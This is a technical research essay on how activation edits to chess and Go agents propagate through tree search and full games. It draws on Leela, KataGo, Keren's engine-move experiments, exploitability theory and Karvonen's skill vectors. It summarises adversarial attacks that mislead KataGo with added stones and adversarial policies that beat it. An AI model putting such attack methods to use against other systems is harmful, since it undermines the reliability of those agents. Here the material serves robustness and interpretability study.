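Newer methods that allow for errors in the value head may not help against an edit. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (Oren, Vadocz and colleagues, 2026) derives a policy update that relies less on uncertain evaluations. It multiplies each move's estimated advantage by τ²/(τ² + σ²), where σ² is the variance of the error in that estimate and τ² is how much true advantages are expected to vary. The paper assumes that errors are unbiased and independent from one position to the next, and reports that the errors in its own search experiments fit a bell curve reasonably well. A steering vector breaks both assumptions because it pushes the evaluations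 of many positions in the same direction. If that push is very consistent, σ² is small and the method leaves the distorted estimate almost unchanged.

Sandmann and colleagues found a small number of puzzles in which a naturally occurring value error defeats the search. They ran the search that Leela uses to generate its training data on all the forgotten puzzles, and it failed to settle on the solution in 49 of them. In most of these, the value head rated the position after the solution as losing, so the search spent few visits there, although Stockfish confirmed that every solution wins. The search stopped after a median of 861 visits, which was enough to overcome the policy head's mistake in the other 99.4% of puzzles.

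Not every value edit persists, though. A uniform error raises A and B alike and leaves the choice between them unchanged, unless one of them leads to a draw by rule, which the search scores exactly. An error confined to one kind of position can also disappear as the search looks further ahead. Suppose an edit makes the value head overrate attacks, so that it scores the position just after an unsound sacrifice too highly. Five moves later the attack has run out and the player is a knight down, and the edited value head may score that position accurately. As the search evaluates more of these later positions, its estimate of the sacrifice falls. Edits that change how the value head scores lasting features, such as pawn structure, should be harder to correct because the distortion remains in every position that the search can reach.

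The search also favors lines whose values the edit has inflated, because it compares many lines and prefers those with the highest values. An agent with an edited value head may therefore steer toward the positions it overrates most, and a larger search gives it more of them to choose from.

### The opponent inside the tree

Half of the moves in the tree belong to the opponent. The agent has no separate model of the opponent, so the search uses the same edited network to predict the replies. The agent therefore plans as if the edit had distorted the opponent's play too.

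An edit can make the value head overrate knights, whichever side owns them. An agent with this edit, playing White, considers a move that lets Black win a pawn by trading a knight for a bishop. The edited value head rates the trade as bad for Black, so the search predicts that Black will avoid it and does not lower its evaluation of White's move. A real opponent makes the trade and keeps the pawn. A longer search does not help, because it gives most of its visits to the reply that the edited network rates best.

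After a policy edit, the agent predicts the opponent's replies more accurately in some parts of the tree than in others, because the prior's influence fades only in positions with many visits. In a search of 1,000 visits, a position three moves ahead might receive only 20, so the edited policy head still largely determines which replies the search considers there. The agent can therefore choose sensibly among its own moves at the root while relying on poor predictions of what happens next.

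Other edits depend on whose turn it is. Suppose an edit adds a fixed amount δ to the value for the player to move, so that whoever is about to move looks better off. The search flips signs on the way back to the root, so an evaluation d moves ahead contributes

(−1)ᵈ · δ

to the agent's estimate. The contribution is positive when it is the agent's turn and negative when it is the opponent's. If the search evaluates equally many positions at even and odd depths below a move, the contributions cancel. If 60% are at even depths, 0.2δ remains. How much the edit favours a move then depends partly on the shape of the tree below it, which has nothing to do with what the edit was supposed to mean. The knight edit does not cancel in this way, because a White knight favours White no matter who is to move.

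The steering vectors of Sandmann and colleagues have a similar dependence, because the researchers measured each concept from the viewpoint of the player to move. If their best vector were applied throughout a search, the agent would pay less attention to the opponent's threats, and the simulated opponent would pay less attention to the agent's. With a small search budget, the agent would probably underestimate the resistance to its attacks. An experimenter could avoid this by applying the vector only in positions where the agent is to move, but would then have to run two versions of the network in the same tree. Comparing the two methods would show how much of the edit's effect comes from mispredicting the opponent.

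### When the network is wrong throughout the tree

The best available evidence on how search handles a disturbance at every step comes from altered boards. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, tried to mislead Go programs by adding one or two meaningless stones, usually inside territory that already belonged to one side. They used a much stronger search, with 800 simulations, to check that the stones left the winning chances nearly unchanged. The extra stones stay on the board in the positions the search explores, so they can disturb both the policy and value heads throughout the tree, as an activation edit would.

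Lan and colleagues attacked KataGo on 19 AlphaGo Zero self-play games. They counted an attack on the policy as successful if adding stones to some position in the game made KataGo choose a losing move. With one added stone, they succeeded in 84% of the games when KataGo did not search. The success rate rose to 100% at 5 search simulations, then fell to 95% at 10, 79% at 25 and 21% at 50. With two added stones, they still succeeded in 68% of the games at 50 simulations.

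In one example, KataGo overlooked a move that would have killed a large group of white stones. Lan and colleagues explain that the move's prior had become so small that KataGo could not find out how good the move was within 50 simulations. A policy edit can cause the same delay.

They also attacked the value estimate, looking for stones that made KataGo misjudge its winning chances by at least 50 percentage points. With one stone, this worked in every game without search and in 53% at 50 simulations. The value error seems to persist longer than the policy error here, as the selection rule would suggest, but with two stones the order is reversed, with 58% for the value attack and 68% for the policy attack. On 19 games, these differences amount to a handful of cases. Fifty simulations is a small search for KataGo, so the results show that a light search does not reliably correct a misled network,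 but leave open how well a heavy one would.

The success rates describe the worst positions that Lan and colleagues could find. An average game offered about 600,000 altered boards, and one success was enough. The mistakes that remained with search were also subtler. Amateur players could recognise all the sampled errors KataGo made without search as moves that turned a win into a loss, but only 70% of those it made with search. If edited agents behave similarly, weak opponents may fail to punish many of the mistakes that survive a search.

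Lan and colleagues placed the stones themselves and had no systematic way to lead KataGo into such a position during a game. An opponent trained against KataGo can lead it into similar positions through its own moves, and has won even when KataGo searched heavily.

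## Why a few altered moves decide the game

A few mistakes by the agent can be enough for its opponent to win. Most moves in a game have little effect on the result, but a few have a large one, so the share of moves that an edit changes is a poor guide to how much the edit affects the result.

The clearest full-game evidence comes from research on cheating. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (Keren, 2026) examines how much a chess player gains by consulting an engine only once or twice a game. Two copies of Stockfish, both limited to about 1500 Elo, played each other, and a full-strength copy replaced some of White's moves. Each score in the table is an average over a million games, with 1 for a win and 0.5 for a draw.

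| White's moves replaced | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.515 |
| One, chosen at random | 0.512 |
| Up to five, chosen at random | 0.585 |
| One, well chosen | 0.705 |
| Up to two, well chosen | 0.822 |

One well-chosen replacement is worth about 140 Elo, and five random ones about 50. In a game of 40 moves a side, changing a well-chosen 2.5% of White's moves therefore had nearly three times the effect of changing 12.5% at random.

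Keren replaced moves with better ones and did not edit activations. Harmful changes may be distributed differently, because a bad enough move can lose the game from almost any position, while a better move can gain only what the weaker player would otherwise have lost.

### The gap between the best move and the next

A simple way to find the moves that matter is to ask an engine for the two best moves in a position and compare their evaluations:

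Δ = |E₁ − E₂|

To find turning points in chess games, Marc Barthelemy (2023) introduced Δ, the difference between the evaluations of the best and second-best moves, in *Statistical analysis of chess games*. One of his examples is the second game of the 2023 World Championship match, which Ding Liren played as White against Ian Nepomniachtchi. Ding's best 13th move was to take a pawn on c5, which Stockfish scored at +19 centipawns. The second-best move scored −58, so Δ was 77, compared with a typical value of about 10. Ding chose neither of these moves but one that scored −65, and he lost the game 16 moves later.

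Δ is the least that an agent can lose by missing the best move, and the actual loss can be much larger. If two moves are equally good and all the others lose a rook, Δ is zero, but an edit that steers the agent away from both still makes it lose a rook.

A large gap can also be trivial, as when the opponent captures a piece and taking back is usually far better than anything else. Almost any player will do it. Barthelemy therefore left out exchanges when he used Stockfish, at depths of 20 to 30, to measure the gaps in about 100 blitz games between humans and 100 games between engines. The remaining gaps roughly followed a power law, with frequency proportional to Δ^−1.84, so gaps above 100 centipawns are only seven or eight times rarer than gaps above 10. Critical positions are a minority, but most games will contain some. He also found that the gaps for White and Black tend to be large at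 the same time, so a dangerous phase gives the opponent chances to go wrong too.

Chacoma and Billoni (2024), in *Emergent Complexity in the Decision-Making Process of Chess Players*, used Stockfish 16 at depth 20 to measure the gap in 7,000 human games, from world championships to beginners' games on Lichess. For the winners of the championship games, they found an exponent of 1.35, which means large gaps were more common than in Barthelemy's sample. Barthelemy excluded exchanges, which may explain part of the difference, but the exponent is probably not the universal constant he suggested.

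They also found that players at every level choose the best move more often when the gap Δ is large. After about the first ten moves, the winners of championship games played the best move more than 90% of the time in positions with an above-average gap. Some of these moves must have been obvious recaptures. A mistake would therefore do serious harm where the gap is large, but it isn't necessarily likely. An edit is most dangerous where the gap is large and the best move is also hard to find.

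The size of the gap depends on the engine. A shallow search may rate two moves equally because it has not reached the point where one of them loses. Chacoma and Billoni point out that an engine that could calculate chess to the end would evaluate every position as a win, a draw or a loss, so every gap would be zero or enormous. Intermediate values come from the engine's uncertainty, and they are useful because they roughly reflect how hard a position is to win or hold. They also assume strong replies, so an opponent who misses a difficult refutation will not gain the advantage the engine predicted.

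### Converting centipawns into winning chances

Centipawns have a further problem, which is that the same loss matters far more in some positions than in others. Lichess gives the example of losing 300 centipawns, which is a major blunder in an equal position and almost irrelevant in one that is already won or lost. The site therefore converts evaluations into winning chances before it labels mistakes. *Exploring the python-chess module*, a post on the site, gives the formula, which simplifies to

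Win% = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208c))

where c is the evaluation in centipawns. The curve is steep around zero and nearly flat at both ends. According to *LLM CHESS* (2025), a benchmark for language models that uses the Lichess cut-offs, a loss of 10 points of Win% counts as an inaccuracy, 20 as a mistake and 30 as a blunder.

In one position from Chacoma and Billoni's paper, only one move keeps White from losing. Moving a rook to e7 attacks the king and queen at once and gives an evaluation of +296 centipawns. The second-best move scores −411, a drop of 707. The table compares this position with a hypothetical one in which White loses the same 707 centipawns but is far ahead.

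| Position | Best move | Move played | Loss in centipawns | Win% before and after | Loss in Win% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White misses the rook move | +296 | −411 | 707 | 74.8 → 18.0 | 56.8 |
| White is already winning easily | +1,707 | +1,000 | 707 | 99.8 → 97.5 | 2.3 |
| Ding's 13th move | +19 | −65 | 84 | 51.7 → 44.0 | 7.7 |

The first two mistakes would count as equally bad by average centipawn loss, even though the first turns a winning position into a losing one and the second hardly changes the result.

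Ding's move shows that the conversion also depends on who is playing. It was a serious concession at that level, but on the Lichess curve it does not even count as an inaccuracy. *Expected Score of Grandmasters based on Evaluation* explains that Lichess fitted its curve to online games by players rated about 2300, so it underestimates how often grandmasters win from a good position. Engines win from such positions even more reliably. The documentation for Stockfish defines an advantage of 100 centipawns as a 50% chance of winning, and since most of the other games would be draws, the expected score is close to 75%, compared with 59% on the Lichess curve. A researcher who tests an edited agent against a strong engine should therefore not use a curve fitted to club players, because it would make many damaging moves look harmless.

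LCZero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) reports that Leela's networks have estimated the chances of a win, a draw and a loss separately since July 2019. These networks don't need the conversion, because the expected score is the chance of a win plus half the chance of a draw. The estimates have to come from the unedited network, because an edit may have distorted the edited network's value head.

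### Fragility and tension

Δ describes one decision, but several researchers have tried to measure whether a whole position is unstable. Such a measure might show when in a game an altered move is most likely to seriously hurt the player's position.

Barthelemy (2024), in *Fragility of Chess positions*, drew each position as a network in which the pieces are nodes and the links show which piece attacks or defends which. A piece is central if many of the shortest chains of attack and defence between other pieces run through it. His fragility score adds up the centrality of every piece under attack:

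F = Σₚ g(p) a(p)

Here g(p) is the centrality of piece p, and a(p) is 1 if the opponent attacks it and 0 otherwise. A high fragility score means a capture could set off a long series of exchanges. In 20,685 games, nearly all by famous players, fragility typically peaked around move 15 or 16, after building up over about eight moves, and took up to 15 moves to subside. The fragile phase lasted roughly twice as long in games between Stockfish and other engines, so the dangerous phase may be longer for an edited engine than for a human.

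In a sample of 1,000 games, Stockfish's evaluations were mostly close to level before the peak in fragility, and large advantages appeared mainly afterwards. This is weaker evidence for a turning point than it seems, because advantages tend to grow as a game goes on, and a split at any other early middlegame move might look similar. The peak also misses many of the moves for which famous games are known. It coincides with Kasparov's 21st move against Karpov in 1985, but in Short's win over Timman it comes 14 moves before Short's famous king march. Calculating fragility requires no engine, so the result doesn't depend on search depth, but it doesn't measure how much a particular move worsens a player's position.

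A related measure suggests an earlier turning point. *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess* (Cerioli, Lee and Servedio, 2025) added contested empty squares to the network and measured tension by how densely the network was connected. It compared 1,200 grandmaster games with 1,200 games between top engines. Evaluations of games that ended in a win began to diverge from those of drawn games around move 15, before tension peaked. If this holds for edited agents, altering a move while tension is still building could matter more than altering one at its peak.

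Go needs a different approach because the stones do not move and a threat can affect distant parts of the board. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) used KataGo's ownership maps, which estimate who will control each point at the end of the game. They divided the board into groups of stones and contested areas, placed an extra stone at random, and recorded how the predicted ownership of each part shifted. Two parts are strongly linked if they are close together and the extra stones tend to affect both. Tension is the largest eigenvalue of the table of links, which is high when many parts of the board depend on one another.

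The data include professional games from 1980 to 2026, amateur games from beginner to expert, and games between programs. Tension rises through the opening and peaks in the middlegame, but it is a poor indicator of decisive moves. In 70 games between AlphaGo and professionals, changes in tension explained on average only about 2% of the variation in how much each move changed the win rate. The largest swing in win rate came about 48 moves before the tension peak, counting both sides' moves. Random play produced the highest tension for most of the game, and beginners produced even more, so high tension does not indicate a well-contested game. The measure may help predict how far a local mistake will spread, though no one has tested that with an edited agent.

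### A ladder and a quiet move

An edit that stays on can make the agent repeat its mistake, and in a Go ladder each repetition raises the price.

Connected stones form a group and share their liberties, the empty points directly next to them. The opponent captures the group by filling its last liberty. If Black has one stone with a single liberty left, in a ladder that works for White, Black should abandon it. Under the usual territory rules, Black then loses about two points, one for the captured stone and one for the point it occupied.

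Now suppose an edit makes Black's network represent a ladder breaker that is not there, as Du's patching did to Leela Zero when it was the attacker. As the defender, Black would try to escape:

1. Black adds a stone, and the group now has two stones and two liberties.
2. White has to fill one of the liberties, or the group gets away. The group is back to one liberty.
3. The edit is still on, so Black still expects to reach a breaker and adds another stone.

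After k of these extensions, White can capture k + 1 stones, worth about 2(k + 1) points. Black loses about 2 points by giving up at once, 12 after five extensions and 42 after twenty. A ladder that crosses most of the board can last even longer. White's stones also form a wall that helps White in the rest of the game.

A position test on the first extension would record a loss of only about two points, because a strong player would stop extending after that move. The rest of the loss comes from White's forced replies, which repeatedly put Black back in the kind of position that the edit makes it misjudge. Tree search could prevent this by reading the ladder to the end, but it would have to search 40 moves deep to cover twenty extensions and their replies.

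In a quiet position, by contrast, an altered move can have no lasting effect. Chacoma and Billoni show one in which White's three best moves score +37, +37 and +35. An edit that replaces the first with the third lowers White's evaluation by two centipawns, or 0.2 points of Win%. White can often play the replaced move a turn later, and the game may then reach the same position as it would have without the edit.

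### Two percent of moves against thirty

The difference between these cases can reverse a comparison between two edits. In a game of 40 moves a side, an edit that changes 2% of the agent's moves changes 0.8 moves per game on average. If all of them are in critical positions and each loses 30 points of Win%, the cutoff for a blunder on Lichess, the average loss is 24 points per game. An edit that changes 30% of moves changes 12 per game. If all of these are in quiet positions and lose 0.2 points each, the total is 2.4 points. When the losses are simply added up, the first edit does ten times as much harm as the second. Because the second edit changes 15 times as many moves, the first does more harm whenever its average loss per altered move is over 15 times as large.

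The result depends on the quiet moves being equally good. If each altered quiet move loses two points, the two edits do the same harm. Small inaccuracies could also lead to more critical positions later. Chacoma and Billoni found larger gaps in games between weak players than in games between strong ones, and the average gap in games of random moves was up to four times that in the championship games. An edit that makes an agent's play slightly less purposeful might therefore lead to harder decisions as the game goes on.

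Weak edits may mostly change moves that matter little. A weak edit is most likely to change the agent's choice when the policy head gives two moves similar probabilities, often because they are about equally good. But the probabilities can also be close in a critical position where the best move looks unnatural, such as a sacrifice. Two edits that change the same number of moves can therefore differ greatly in their effect, depending on how often they change moves in such positions.

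Even a gap measured in winning chances does not fully predict what a changed move is worth. White scored 0.656 when Keren chose the single replacement by its immediate gain, and 0.705 with a method that estimated each replacement's effect on the final result, given how both weak players would continue, and waited if a better opportunity seemed likely.

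## How the opponent's reply can enlarge, cancel or reverse an edit

Keren's experiment showed that the value of an altered move depends on how both players continue. Game theory gives an exact way to add up the effects of all the moves an edit alters in a game, and it shows where the opponent matters.

### The edit as a change of strategy

A strategy gives a probability to each legal move in every position a player might face. The unedited agent's strategy, π, includes the effect of any tree search, and the edit replaces π with π′. Chess and Go are two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

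Suppose the opponent has a fixed strategy, ν, which may be strong but gives the same move probabilities in a given position whatever agent it faces. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) points out that the game then becomes a single-agent problem. The opponent is part of the environment, so each of the agent's moves leads to the possible next positions with fixed probabilities. The simplest case is a puzzle with one scripted reply. *Value Function Approximation in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2013) notes that a two-player game reduces to a single-agent problem when the opponent has only one action available.

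Let J(π, ν) be the agent's average score against ν, with a draw counting as half a win. The effect of the edit is J(π′, ν) − J(π, ν). Let V(s) be the average score of the unedited agent from position s, and V(s, a) its average score if it first plays move a and then continues as usual. The difference between them is the advantage of the move:

A(s, a) = V(s, a) − V(s)

A positive advantage means that the move is better than the unedited agent's average choice in that position. The performance-difference identity, which Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved for problems in which later rewards count for less, takes this form in a game that ends after a finite number of moves:

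J(π′, ν) − J(π, ν) = E[A(s₀, a₀) + A(s₁, a₁) + A(s₂, a₂) + …]

The average, E, is over the positions the edited agent reaches and the moves it makes in games against ν. But the advantages still come from the old strategy, so they measure what would happen if the unedited agent took over after the move.

The identity can be explained by tracking V for the current position through one of the edited agent's games. V starts at J(π, ν) and ends at the game's result. Each of the agent's moves changes V by that move's advantage. The opponent's replies also change V, but these changes average out to zero because V(s, a) already takes the opponent's usual replies into account. So on average, the total change in V is the sum of the advantages.

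The opponent's replies help determine which positions the edited agent reaches. They also determine the advantages in the sum, because V, the value of a position, depends on how the opponent plays from then on. The same is true of the version of the sum in *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2026), which applies when one player changes strategy and the others do not. Centipawn loss assumes strong play from both sides, so it can differ a lot from the advantage against a particular opponent.

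### A quiet move or a sacrifice

In a hypothetical position, the agent can choose between a quiet move, which wins 55% of the time, and a sacrifice. The sacrifice wins only 20% of the time if the opponent finds the refutation, and 85% if not. There are no draws. If the opponent finds the refutation with probability q, the sacrifice wins with probability

0.20q + 0.85(1 − q) = 0.85 − 0.65q

An edit makes the sacrifice 30 percentage points more likely, at the expense of the quiet move. It therefore changes the agent's chance of winning by

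0.30 × (0.85 − 0.65q − 0.55) = 0.30 × (0.30 − 0.65q)

The table applies the identity to three opponents, assuming that the unedited agent sacrifices 10% of the time and the edited agent 40%.

| Opponent finds the refutation | 20% | 46% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sacrifice wins | 72% | 55% | 26.5% |
| Advantage of the sacrifice (points) | +15.3 | 0 | −25.7 |
| Advantage of the quiet move (points) | −1.7 | 0 | +2.9 |
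| Effect of the edit (points) | +5.1 | 0 | −8.6 |

For example, against the opponent who finds the refutation 20% of the time, the edited agent gains 0.4 × 15.3 − 0.6 × 1.7 = 5.1 points. The edit changes the move probabilities in the same way in all three columns, but it helps if the opponent finds the refutation less than about 46% of the time (0.30/0.65) and does harm otherwise.

These figures apply once the position is on the board, and the opponent can influence how often that happens. If the position comes up in one game out of ten, the loss of 8.6 points averages out to 0.9 points per game. But an opponent who knows the refutation might choose openings that lead there, and if it reaches the position in half of its games, the average loss rises to 4.3 points.

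### Why a position test can give the wrong total

The example so far assumes the agent plays normally after the sacrifice, but in a real game the edit is still on. Suppose the edited agent handles the attack badly, so that it wins 70% instead of 85% of the games in which the opponent misses the refutation. If the opponent finds the refutation 20% of the time, the edited agent reaches this attack in 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% of games. Its later mistakes lower its overall win rate by 0.32 × 15 = 4.8 percentage points, and the total effect of the edit falls from 5.1 points to 0.3.

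A position test that used positions from the unedited agent's games would miss most of this loss, because that agent reaches the attack in only 8% of games. The test would measure a loss of 1.2 points and predict a total gain of 3.9.

The unedited agent's positions can also be used correctly. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026), which credits the identity to Howard (1960) as well as to Kakade and Langford, reverses the roles of the two strategies, so that the positions come from the old strategy's games and the value of each move is calculated with the new strategy playing on afterwards. In the example, the sacrifice then wins 60% of the time, only 5 points more than the quiet move. The extra sacrifices gain 1.5 points and the mistakes in the attack lose 1.2, so the net gain is again 0.3 points.

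| Positions from the games of | Agent that plays on after the move | Choice of sacrifice | Play in the attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The edited agent | Unedited | +5.1 | −4.8 | +0.3 |
| The unedited agent | Edited | +1.5 | −1.2 | +0.3 |
| The unedited agent | Unedited | +5.1 | −1.2 | +3.9 |

The researcher therefore has to play out games with the edited agent at some point, either to collect positions or to find out how good its moves are.

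Kakade and Langford call the total in the last row the policy advantage, and they worked out when it reliably predicts an improvement. They considered an agent that uses the new strategy on a random share m of its turns and the old one on the rest. If m is small enough, a positive policy advantage guarantees a better result, because the agent rarely reaches positions created by its own altered moves. But the possible error grows with the square of m. At m = 1, which corresponds to an edit that is always on, the result can be much worse despite a positive policy advantage.

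For a game in which the agent has T turns, the same argument guarantees an improvement if

mT < Ā / ε

where Ā is the average gain per turn on the old strategy's positions, and ε is the largest expected gain or loss per turn in any position. An edit that gains 0.2 points on average but loses 20 in its worst position has a ratio of 0.01, so the guarantee covers only an agent that uses the edit about once in a hundred games. This is a worst-case bound, and most edits would probably do better. A researcher could check by switching the edit on for random turns and seeing whether its effect grows in proportion to m.

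### The three outcomes

Let P be the change in expected score that a position test predicts, and G the change in full games against a particular opponent, in the same units. If P is not zero, the opponent's replies

- enlarge the effect if G has the same sign as P and is further from zero
- cancel it if G is zero, or too small to matter
- reverse it if G has the opposite sign to P.

If G has the same sign but is closer to zero, the replies have only weakened the effect.

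Suppose a researcher bases the position test on games between club players, who find the refutation a third of the time. The test predicts a gain of 2.5 points. In games, the gain is roughly twice that against the opponent who finds the refutation 20% of the time, disappears against the one who finds it 46% of the time, and becomes a loss against the one who finds it 90% of the time.

Whether an edit's effect counts as enlarged, cancelled or reversed depends on which replies the position test assumes. A test that assumes perfect replies would predict a loss of 10.5 points, because the opponent would always find the refutation. Against that prediction, the opponent who finds it 20% of the time reverses the effect, and the one who finds it 90% of the time weakens it slightly. Because the same games can be labelled differently, a researcher who reports a reversal should say which replies the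 test assumed.

An edit can also have an average effect of zero and still change the results of individual games. At 46%, the edited agent wins some games it would otherwise have lost and loses about as many it would otherwise have won. Against a slightly better or worse opponent, these gains and losses would no longer cancel out. But if the effect is zero because the game soon returns to a position that would have arisen anyway, it should stay at zero against most opponents.

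One can also ask how much of the effect is due to the replies. In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) split the effect of changing a single action into a part that passes through everyone's later actions and a part that passes through changes in the state of the world. In one simulated sepsis case, the patient's treatment failed, but a different treatment at step 10 would have had an 82% chance of success. They attributed 45.6% of this effect to how the clinician and an AI assistant would have acted afterwards, and the rest to the patient's condition.

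Their method replays the case with some of the later actions held fixed. This is difficult in chess, because the opponent's original reply may be illegal or senseless after a different move. A simple alternative is to compare the actual replies with perfect ones. Against perfect replies, the edit in the example loses 10.5 points. An opponent who finds the refutation with probability q gives back, on average, 19.5 × (1 − q) points by missing it. If q is 20%, this is 15.6 points, which turns the loss of 10.5 into a gain of 5.1.

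### Worse moves that win more games

Leela's odds games, which it starts without one of its pieces, suggest that this kind of reversal happens in practice. Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) describes a contempt setting, where the user enters the rating difference between the players. Grandmaster Matthew Sadler explains in *setting up wdl contempt for leela in nibbler* that if Leela's opponent is supposed to be 400 Elo weaker, Leela looks for sharper play to match. In odds games, Sadler writes, the best moves matter much less than keeping up the tension, and Leela often has to accept an even worse position, perhaps by sacrificing more pawns, to get winning chances. An engine that assumed perfect replies would evaluate many of these moves as mistakes.

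A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, who says they are unsure of the facts, adds that until recently the network for these games had no contempt, and that it played worse beyond about 1,000 search steps because the search would find refutations of its best ideas. If this is right, the extra search protected Leela against replies that its human opponents would rarely have found. These are observations by developers and players, not controlled experiments, and none of them involves activation edits. Still, an edit that makes an agent bolder might well have a similar effect against weak opponents.

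### What the agent can guarantee

So far the opponent's strategy has been fixed. If the opponent can choose its strategy with the agent in mind, what matters is the worst result that any opponent could inflict. The strategy that does this is the best response. Timbers and colleagues define the value of the game, or minimax value, as

v* = max_π min_ν J(π, ν)

This is the highest average score that a player can guarantee against every possible opponent. If the agent plays each colour half the time, v* is 0.5, because both players are then in the same situation. An agent's exploitability is how far its guaranteed result falls short of this:

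exploitability of π = v* − min_ν J(π, ν)

A strategy is optimal if its exploitability is zero. No edit can raise the guaranteed result of an optimal strategy, because that result is already v*, the highest that any strategy, including the edited one, can guarantee.

An edit to an optimal strategy can raise its score against a weak opponent, because optimal play does not necessarily take advantage of mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, the optimal strategy of choosing at random only breaks even against someone who always plays rock. Timbers and colleagues found that a nearly optimal program for Leduc poker, a simplified form of poker, won only 30% of what it could have won from a weak, highly exploitable agent. But a strategy that punishes an opponent's habits usually becomes exploitable itself. A Lichess blog post explains this using rock-paper-scissors, where a player who switches to paper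 to beat rock will lose to scissors.

Real chess and Go agents are not optimal, so an edit can raise or lower the result they can guarantee. Suppose that the sacrifice and the quiet move are the agent's only choices and that the winning chances after each stay the same. An opponent who plays a best response always finds the refutation, so an agent that sacrifices with probability p can guarantee a winning chance of 0.55 − 0.35p. An edit that raises p from 10% to 40% lowers this guarantee from 51.5% to 41%, although it adds 5.1 percentage points against the opponent who finds the refutation 20% of the time. An edit that lowers p from 40% to 10% would raise the guarantee by 10.5 points.

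An agent's guaranteed win rate depends on its worst weakness. Suppose one opponent can hold an agent to a 20% win rate by luring it into ladders it misjudges, and another can hold it to 30% by attacking its corners. An edit that fixes only the corners leaves the guarantee at 20%, while one that fixes only the ladders raises it to 30%, however well the agent then does against the first opponent.

There is a general limit here. Let b be the best response to the unedited agent and b′ the best response to the edited one. Then

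J(π′, b′) − J(π, b′) ≤ change in the guaranteed result ≤ J(π′, b) − J(π, b)

Both inequalities hold because each best response does at least as well against the agent it targets as the other best response would. The right-hand side is the improvement against the old best response, so retesting against that opponent can overstate how much safer the edited agent is, but never understate it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, a defence stopped the first adversary's trick, but a second adversary, trained against the defended KataGo, beat it in another way.

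In chess and Go, exploitability is also a very coarse measure. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program that loses to one clever line is as exploitable as a program that always resigns, because both lose every game against a best response. If an agent already has such a weakness, an edit can add ten more without changing its exploitability. They therefore suggest also measuring how much training an opponent needs to find a winning strategy. Even then, an opponent's failure to find one is weak evidence that none exists. Their method learned to beat an early version of their AlphaZero-style chess agent but not later versions. They think the opponent may never have won a game from which it could learn.

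### How much the opponent adapts

An opponent can adapt to an edit at three levels. At the simplest level, it only answers moves. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022) calls this kind of strategy a Markov policy, because it depends only on the current position. Stockfish in Karvonen's experiment is roughly this type of opponent. The identity applies directly here, and the edit has a fixed effect against this opponent, so playing more games gives a more precise estimate of it.

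Other opponents learn about the agent during the game. A person who has just faced one unsound sacrifice may check the next one more carefully. Suppose an opponent starts out thinking it equally likely that the agent sacrifices 10% or 40% of the time when it has the chance. After one sacrifice, the probability of the 40% rate rises to 80%, and after a second to 94%. An opponent that expects the sacrifice might find the refutation 90% of the time instead of 20%, and the edit would then change from a gain to a loss partway through the game.

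The identity still holds in this case if "position" includes all the moves played so far, because the opponent's way of learning from them is a fixed strategy. But the value of the same arrangement of pieces can now depend on how the players reached it, so a test that starts in the middle of a game may miss the opponent's learning. An edit that changes the agent's moves only once or twice in a game gives the opponent little to learn from in that game, but the evidence accumulates over a match.

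An opponent retrained between games can adapt much further, and it approaches a best response if the training works well enough. The agent faces a new single-agent problem after each round of training, which is how *Regret Minimization and Convergence to Equilibria in General-sum Markov Games* (2022) treats players whose strategies change from round to round. The measured effect can go from +5.1 points to zero and then to −8.6 as the opponent learns the refutation, so the result depends on when the researcher stops training.

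Retraining can also benefit the side with the unusual strategy. Leela Chess Zero's *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports that Leela became substantially stronger at knight odds after further training on games against an engine that imitates strong human play. This training changed the network's weights to prepare Leela for a type of opponent, and the opponent was not trained to counter Leela.

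To isolate the effect of an edit against retrained opponents, a researcher needs to train one opponent against the edited agent and another, for equally long, against the unedited agent. Otherwise the comparison also includes improvements that the opponent would have made anyway. In the example, the opponent trained against the unedited agent sees a quarter as many sacrifices as the one trained against the edited agent. Suppose it learns to find the refutation 50% of the time, while the other opponent finds it 90% of the time. The unedited agent then wins 54.8% of its games and the edited agent 43.6%, so the edit lowers the win rate by about 11 points. When both agents face the opponent that finds the refutation 90% of the time, the edit lowers it by 8.6 points. The drop is larger with separately trained opponents because the edited agent's frequent sacrifices gave its opponent more practice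 in refuting them.

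## Skill vectors in a chess language model tested over full games

Karvonen's experiment with a skill vector is the clearest full-game test of an activation edit so far. The edited and unedited models played the same fixed opponent, so the difference between their scores directly measures J(π′, ν) − J(π, ν), including the effects of the opponent's replies and the edited model's later moves.

### How Karvonen built the vector

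His models learned from the moves of human games, without the players' ratings. But strong and weak players choose different moves, so a model can predict the next move better if it estimates how strong the players are.

To find out whether the models do this, Karvonen trained a probe to predict White's rating from the activations between turns 25 and 35. Its average error was 150 Elo, compared with 215 for a probe on an untrained network. Most players in the data have similar ratings, so even a poor probe gets fairly close. He therefore trained a second probe that only had to distinguish players below 1550 from players above 2050. It was right 90.5% of the time on the 16-layer model and 88.6% on the 8-layer model, compared with about 70% on untrained networks.

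The skill vector, the difference between the average activations in 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones, comes from the same stage of the game. Karvonen calculated one for each layer and added a multiple of it at several layers. The settings that worked best were:

| Model | Aim | Layers edited | Strength at each layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers | Better play | Last 5 | +0.1 |
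| 16 layers | Worse play | All but the first | −0.1 |
| 8 layers | Better play | Last 4 | +0.1 |
| 8 layers | Worse play | Last 5 | −0.2 |

The small additions at each layer accumulate in the residual stream. If the vectors at all layers were the same, the edit for better play would shift the 16-layer model's final activations by half the average difference between strong and weak games, and the edit for worse play would shift them by one and a half times that difference. These estimates are rough, because the vectors differ between layers and each layer also processes what earlier layers added.

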